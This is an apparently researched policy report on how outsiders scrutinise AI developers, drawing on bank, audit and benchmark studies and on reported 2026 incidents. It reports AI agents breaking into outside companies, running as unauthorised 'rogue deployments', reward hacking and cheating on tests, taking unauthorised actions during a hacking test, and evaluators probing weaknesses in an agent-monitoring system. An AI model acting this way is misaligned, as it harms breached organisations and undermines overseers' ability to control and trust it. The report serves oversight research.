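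The audits reduced a sitting mayor's chance of re-election by about 20%, and the effect was larger in towns with a local radio station. In the published version of the study, mayors with clean reports gained from the audit if their town had a station. Voters were therefore distinguishing honest mayors from dishonest ones, not just punishing every mayor who was audited.

The lottery makes the main result unusually reliable, but radio stations were not placed at random. A town with a station may also have better-educated voters, more competitive politics or more lawyers. The radio result is therefore good evidence that the audit worked better where people could easily learn about it, but weaker evidence that adding a station elsewhere would have had the same effect.

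Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) tested whether audits under the same programme changed later behaviour. The lottery had drawn some towns more than once, so the researchers compared corruption in towns being audited for the first time with corruption in towns that had been audited before. Corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited towns, which were also about 20% more likely to face legal action afterwards. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to politicians' fear of legal penalties and a smaller part to voters.

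A mayor who has been through one audit may also have learned how to hide corruption from the next, which would make the fall look larger than it was. Even if the 8% fall is accurate, it is modest for a programme that could end a political career. Publishing the audits helped voters choose but did not replace prosecution.

For AI, the closest equivalent of an election is a decision that outsiders have to make, such as whether a hospital renews a contract or whether investors buy shares in a new listing. The equivalent of local radio is someone who can explain a technical report to the people deciding.

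### Depositors who no longer had to check

A guarantee can reduce scrutiny even when information is available. Eight American states set up deposit insurance between 1908 and 1917, before the federal scheme of the 1930s. These schemes covered only state-chartered banks, so nearby national banks were uninsured. Depositors at both kinds of bank could read about their bank's finances, but only those at national banks risked losing their savings.

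Calomiris and Jaremski, in *Stealing Deposits* (2019), compared insured and uninsured banks. Depositors at uninsured banks moved money away from the weaker ones. Insured banks largely escaped this pressure, attracted deposits from uninsured competitors and used them to take more risk. By 1930 all eight state deposit insurance schemes had collapsed.

Insured and uninsured banks differed from the start. Bankers could choose between a state and a national charter, and some states made insurance voluntary, so reckless bankers may have chosen to be insured. Most of the schemes were also in farming states, where crop prices rose sharply during the First World War and then fell, which would have hurt risky lenders whatever depositors did. Comparing banks in the same place at the same time removes part of the problem, but it doesn't account for bankers choosing their own charters.

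The result agrees with what happened in New York in 1933 and 1934, when hiding bank balance sheets stopped affecting deposits once federal insurance began.

Protecting small savers does little harm as long as somebody else checks the bank, because few savers can judge its loans. The lenders and investors behind an AI developer are mostly professionals who can demand documents before they provide billions of dollars, so guaranteeing their money would reduce scrutiny more.

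### Whether to publish the test itself

Besides deciding whether to publish an audit's results, a government must decide whether to publish the test in advance. If it does, outsiders can check whether the test makes sense, but the company can prepare for the exact questions on it.

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) studies this problem for banks. In the paper's model, revealing the regulator's methods encourages banks to game the test, while keeping them secret can deter useful lending. Suppose a bank could earn $10 million from a worthwhile loan, but failing the test would cost it $30 million. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that the loan will make it fail under the secret model, the expected cost is $12 million, so it doesn't lend. If the regulator published the model, the bank would know whether the loan was acceptable, but it would also learn which dangerous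 loans the model wrongly treats as safe and could make as many of those as it liked.

The regulator can instead keep the secret and make the test easier. If the chance of failing because of the loan falls to 20%, the expected cost is $6 million, and the bank makes the loan. But an easier test also lets some weak banks pass. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may therefore still be best, for example when a shortage of capital would not do too much damage.

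The Federal Reserve has moved towards publishing its stress-test models. Banking groups sued it in December 2024, arguing that it was setting their capital requirements by secret methods. In October 2025 it proposed to publish the models and to invite comments on them, and on each year's scenarios, before using them. Michael Barr, the former head of supervision, opposed the plan. In February 2026 the Fed kept banks' existing stress-test requirements in place until 2027 so that it could consider the comments before calculating new ones.

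The Financial Services Forum, which represents large banks, argued that the Fed had released too little information for anyone to judge how its stress test models respond to different inputs and assumptions. Banks benefit from an easier test, but the complaint is still reasonable. Outsiders can't find mistakes in a model they can't examine, and a bank that fails the test because of a mistake has no good way to prove it.

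Flannery and colleagues looked for gaming in the years when the Fed's models were mostly secret. They checked whether banks had shifted their lending in response to the test results, for example towards types of loan on which the Fed projected low losses, and found no significant shift. They could see only broad categories of loan, so they would have missed a bank that swapped safe mortgages for riskier ones. Banks could also only guess at the Fed's formulas then, and full publication would make gaming easier. Flannery and colleagues also pass on a warning from the economist Til Schuermann that banks might copy the Fed's model for their own use. If the whole industry relies on one model, every bank will miss the same risks.

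Gaming is a bigger problem for AI tests than for bank tests. A bank that sees that the Fed dislikes a certain kind of loan may sell those loans, which reduces that risk even if the bank takes on another. A developer that trains a model on the questions in a safety test may get a model that answers them correctly but is no safer otherwise. A published AI test can therefore lose its value much faster than a published bank test.

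### A simulation of open and secret benchmarks

No real experiment has compared open and secret AI tests across a whole market, but *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, simulated such a comparison. Its result is only a hypothesis about how a real market might behave.

The simulation covers 40 months and includes six AI developers, a group of funders, a regulator, the media and 51 kinds of customer. Developers compete on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing models. In one version, language models make the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator, and in another, simple fixed rules determine them. Each developer's model has a level of ability in six areas, such as coding, reasoning and safety. Each benchmark weights these areas differently, and customers care about a somewhat different mix.

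Dave and colleagues compared a market in which all 13 benchmarks were public with one in which all of them were secret. They measured the gap between a model's benchmark score and how well the model satisfied the customers whose needs the benchmark was meant to reflect. A smaller gap means the score is a better guide to customer satisfaction.

Secrecy reduced the gap on ten of the benchmarks and widened it on three, which tested clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions. The gap widened on those three in all ten runs with language models, so the pattern was not random noise within the simulation. When decisions followed fixed rules, secrecy reduced the gap on nine benchmarks.

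A secret test may not measure the same thing as its public description. Suppose a model scores 50 on medical knowledge and 80 on reasoning. If the public version of a clinical test gives knowledge 65% of the weight and reasoning 35%, the model scores 60.5. If the secret version weights them equally, the same model scores 65. It looks better at medicine although it has not improved, and customers who rely on the score will be disappointed. When the researchers kept the tests secret but left the weights unchanged, they found no stable pattern.

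The simulation's main weakness is that the researchers chose how the secret versions would differ. That difference represents several real problems at once, including models memorising public questions, so the simulation can't show which problem matters most. The results also depend on whose needs are counted, and would have reversed for four of the 13 benchmarks if measured against the customers who cared most about safety. Dave and colleagues present the work as a source of ideas to test and say it "predicts no real market".

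An official who keeps audit tasks secret should let an independent reviewer confirm that they measure what the official has publicly said they measure. The official could also publish the method and scoring rules in advance and release each set of tasks once it is retired. This would let outsiders check old tests thoroughly without letting developers train on the current one.

### Which results carry over to AI

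| Setting | Comparison | Effect on scrutiny | How far it carries over to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed tests of the largest US banks | Tested and untested banks, before and after | More than four extra analysts per bank; larger price movements | Partly: officials had years of access to the banks, and analysts could check their forecasts |
| Tests run by mid-sized US banks | Banks above and below $10bn | About 5% fewer analysts; prices followed the market more closely | Fairly well for safety reports that developers write themselves, but the evidence is weaker |
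| Inspections of US audit firms | Companies whose auditors had and had not been inspected | Share prices reacted almost 20% more to earnings surprises | Well as a model for checking AI evaluators, less well as a forecast of the size of the gain |
| Brazilian municipal audits | Towns audited before and after an election | Re-election chances about 20% lower, more so with local radio | Well on timing and publicity, but spending records are easier to judge than model behaviour |
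| Early state deposit insurance | Insured and uninsured banks | Depositors put less pressure on insured banks | Well for guarantees to lenders and investors |
| Simulated AI benchmarks | Public and secret tests | Scores became a better guide on 10 of 13 tests and a worse one on 3 | A hypothesis only |

Outside scrutiny was most informative where a public body had its own access and did not rely on the company's account. The Fed's own tests and the inspections of audit firms fit this pattern, and the Gujarat pollution trial points the same way. A long, honest safety report from a developer can tell readers less than a shorter one from someone the developer did not choose. But none of these studies compared an official test with a company-run test of the same firms, so the pattern could have other causes.

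The evidence on timing is firmer because Brazil chose which municipalities to audit by lottery. Voters used the audits when the findings came out before an election and a local broadcaster could report them. An AI audit after an incident should be scheduled for publication before the next big decision, such as a government contract, a share sale or the release of the developer's next model. Officials could brief specialist journalists and researchers on the full report when they publish the summary.

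Varying the audit tasks also seems to help. The Fed's loss projections became easier to predict as its stress tests settled into a routine, and a developer will learn an auditor's habits at least as quickly as a bank does. Changing every task each time makes results somewhat harder to compare from year to year, but keeping a small core of tasks fixed and replacing the rest would preserve some comparability.

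The feedback that holds outsiders accountable for their judgements is the hardest thing to copy for AI developers. Banks report earnings every three months, so an analyst's careless forecasts soon prove wrong. The studies of banks and accounting firms could measure scrutiny partly because they had regular results to check judgements against. An outsider who wrongly judges a developer's safeguards adequate may go uncorrected for years, and a sound judgement can look wrong after one unlucky incident. Researchers will need other ways to tell whether an audit has improved scrutiny, such as testing whether outsiders find planted faults more often once they have the audit's data.

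There are too few frontier developers to repeat the Brazilian lottery with whole companies. But an official could draw lots to decide which of a developer's systems to audit first, and then check whether outside researchers find more problems in the systems with published audits than in those not yet audited.

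## Outside scrutiny of AI developers since July 2026

Outsiders examine frontier developers in four main ways, each of which depends on something they don't control. Evaluators need the company's permission, journalists need sources, researchers need public models or records, and plaintiffs need a judge to let their case proceed. Since the Hugging Face attack, evaluators have gained a lot of access, but the company staff they and journalists rely on have more reason to be careful.

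### What each group depends on

Evaluators see more than any other outside group, but companies set the terms of their access. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says that companies share private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Some testers get days with a model instead of weeks, and they often share a single connection that limits how much they can test.

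METR, at least, is limited more by access than by money. It takes no funding from AI companies, though it acknowledges using a lot of free access to their models. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It could easily have paid for the free access it used in the OpenAI inquiry, but only OpenAI could supply the transcripts.

METR has been unusually open about how this dependence affects its work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). None of the four could veto the final report. But a company could quit without METR revealing that it had taken part, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR also set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions and dropped some unflattering claims that were neither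 solid nor central to its conclusions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a customer choosing a developer would want them.

Researchers can test public models and publish comparisons without asking permission, but they can't test a model that a company hasn't released, such as the one behind most of the July attack.

Journalists can learn about internal events from people willing to talk to them. *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), from the consumer group Public Citizen, cites a Reuters story of 24 July in which sources said that OpenAI had not noticed the attack for a week. OpenAI published its full timeline a month later. Public Citizen also credits Reuters and Axios with reporting that the agents had got into a second company's systems, which a customer ran on the cloud provider Modal. Time magazine quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents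 have been happening for a while", and Senator Blumenthal's office then used the remark to demand a full list of incidents from the company.

Litigants can compel documents, but only those relevant to their claim.

### Where scrutiny has widened

Companies have disclosed more since OpenAI's announcement. Besides Anthropic's break-ins, Charnock and colleagues list a case that NPR reported in August, in which a badly configured test let one of Meta's models reach the internet and compromise another company's systems. OpenAI says it now shares more about cases where its models misbehave, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. OpenAI also cancelled the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, citing safety concerns.

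Outside evaluators gained more access to AI developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. Both companies signed agreements that autumn. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses, as METR had at Anthropic in March.

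Evaluators with more access also hold more sensitive material that could be stolen. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Incidents can also happen during evaluations. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from September, notes that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic planned to have METR review its incidents.

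On 1 December, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which lets buyers compare models on 17 tests. One test measures *reward hacking*, or passing a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

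The large gaps are more informative than the small ones because the test has only 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic could depend on a single scenario, but Gemini's 62.8% could not. The ranking also changes with the hazard being tested. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in what it reads, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts only 2.3% of the time.

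Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings. It built some new tests with Nvidia and still reported poor results for Nvidia's models, which is reassuring. But its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of the board's safety committee. That connection is relevant when OpenAI comes first, and ideally someone else would repeat the test.

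Earlier figures came from the UK government's AISI. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on hacking tasks. These tasks differ from Gray Swan's, so comparing the two sets of rates can't show whether OpenAI's models have improved.

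### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not specify the information. The Wall Street Journal reported that the allegation involved sharing confidential material with an outside safety organisation, and that OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

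The researchers reject this account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says he was told, without details or anything in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and adds that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni was accused of speaking too much to outside safety groups and denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

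Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. A company can have legal and privacy reasons for not publishing a personnel file, so its silence proves little either way.

The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but so far it hasn't. METR's results on the monitoring system came out about three weeks later, and METR was one of the four groups in OpenAI's November agreements.

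The effect on the remaining staff is harder to see and may matter more. Charnock and colleagues point out that employees may tell on-site evaluators things they would not report through formal channels or have not raised with managers. They list this as a risk to the developer's secrets, but it is also much of the reason for having evaluators on site. Wang wrote that the message to colleagues was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, an unexplained dismissal leaves staff unsure which conversations are safe.

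In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the researchers asked the company to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI would have said so whatever it intended, and he treats clear rules as a key early test. That seems right, because written rules would also protect OpenAI from real leaks.

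### Demands on evaluators

The FTC's investigation could also make evaluators more cautious. Reuters reported on 30 September, citing one source, that the agency planned to demand information and compel testimony from developers and the evaluator METR (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI, source says*). The FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic two weeks later. According to CBS News, Axios reported at the time that demands to third parties would follow. The FTC has not publicly confirmed a demand to METR.

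METR holds information about several competitors. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, staff use codenames for unreleased models, and only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with. A broad FTC demand could put all this information in one government file, along with the private reports METR wrote for each company in its pilot. Developers that expect this will share less with METR next time. The FTC would gain an account that the companies did not write, but it could get most of that by demanding the companies' copies of METR's reports.

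Charnock and colleagues cite a 2020 ruling in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on how hackers had breached its systems. They argue that if outside assessments stay voluntary, rulings like this leave companies that invite scrutiny more legally exposed than those that refuse it, so fewer will invite it.

In September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested that developers who instruct agents in hacking tests should be liable for any resulting harm, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Much of the public evidence about such tests came from the companies' own reports, so lawyers might well advise developers to publish less.

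Charnock and colleagues argue that developers will largely have to accept this risk, since an assessment that could never embarrass anyone would give no assurance. They also suggest that evaluators warn the developer of a legal demand and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. Making assessments compulsory would be a stronger solution, because a company would then gain nothing by refusing. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, told Axios that the industry needs rules enforced "uniformly and fairly" (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). Arnold and Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams, want a federal body that can compel developers to hand over documents and bring in groups like METR.

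Officials could also reduce the penalty, though not the compensation owed to victims, for developers that come forward first. In the 2026 cases, at least, the threat of enforcement did not end disclosure. Anthropic published its October incidents nine days after the news of the FTC investigation. Nobody knows what Anthropic or other developers would have published without the investigation.

### What caused the changes

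| Change | Best-supported cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's search of old test runs, July | OpenAI's announcement | Anthropic's own account |
| OpenAI's promise of wider access, 12 September | Concern over the incidents, and Anthropic's earlier promise | KJZZ's report; a critical Senate letter came three days before, but only the order is known |
| Incident reports to the European Commission | EU law | The law requires them |
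| Anthropic's disclosures of 9 October | Unknown | They came after the FTC news and during preparations for a share sale |
| Anthropic's warning to investors about rogue agents | The share sale | US law makes companies describe serious risks to buyers |
| OpenAI's agreements with evaluators, November | Its September promise, at least partly | The FTC demands and the White House Accord also came before them |
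| Gray Swan's tracker | Gray Swan's own decision | Kolter hopes for a "race to the top", but it is too early to see one |

Governments deserve less credit for the wider access than the timing suggests. Amodei and Altman made their promises before the White House Accord of 29 September, and METR had tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside in March, before the July attack. The Accord may have made the promises harder to abandon, and it should bring auditors to companies that had made no such promises.

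Ferguson opened the FTC investigation before the agents reached Hugging Face, according to Reuters' source, so the attack did not cause it either. The attack may still have shaped the FTC's questions about security incidents.

The disclosures that governments clearly compelled have gone mostly to officials. The public has not seen the reports to the Commission or the answers to the FTC. The main exception is the September announcement by the prime minister of Australia, which was itself a victim.

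### Measuring whether scrutiny is improving

Four measures would help show whether outsiders are learning more. None has a reliable series yet, but some figures exist.

| Measure | Value in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Incidents that outsiders found first | 3 of 7 well-documented cases |
| Time from event to disclosure | 10 days for Hugging Face, 81 for the false police tip, over three months for Claude's first break-in |
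| Findings published against a company's wishes | No count exists |
| Forecasts that later incidents confirm | One partial success |

Outsiders found the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents' posts on a German wiki (although OpenAI's staff may have known) and the attempt on the Department of Education's website. Anthropic itself found its three break-ins and the false tip. The sample is tiny, and OpenAI's own review has since led it to notify dozens of organisations, which would sharply cut the share of incidents found by outsiders. That would be good news if it only meant that OpenAI had become better at searching, so it is more useful to count the incidents that outsiders found and the developer had missed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents misbehaving. That list would be a good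 start if it included who found each case.

The average delay can also mislead. If a company discloses one incident after 7 days, then searches its old logs and discloses three more from 150 days earlier, its average delay jumps from 7 days to 114, although it has become more open. Researchers should instead group incidents by when they happened and measure what share became public within, say, 90 days. They would have to revise the figure as older incidents emerge.

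The closest available figure on findings that a company wanted to suppress comes from the OpenAI inquiry, where the company allowed 30 of more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. A low number of disputes could mean that companies are tolerant or that evaluators have stopped asking. METR could resolve this by publishing how many redactions companies requested, how many it contested and how many it won.

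Forecasts test whether evaluators understand the risk or only describe the last accident. METR judged that agents inside the four companies in February and March could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop. It expected such deployments to become harder to stop within months. The July attack fits this forecast well, but METR said only that rogue deployments were plausible, so the forecast could hardly have been proved wrong even if no attack had happened.

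Probabilities would fix this. Suppose one evaluator had put the chance of an agent breaking into an outside company by December at 70%, and another had put it at 10%. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened. The first evaluator would then score 0.09 and the second 0.81, where lower is better. One event is too little to judge either evaluator by, but a few dozen forecasts a year would start to show which evaluators are more accurate. METR tentatively plans to repeat its assessment in late 2026 and could give probabilities then.
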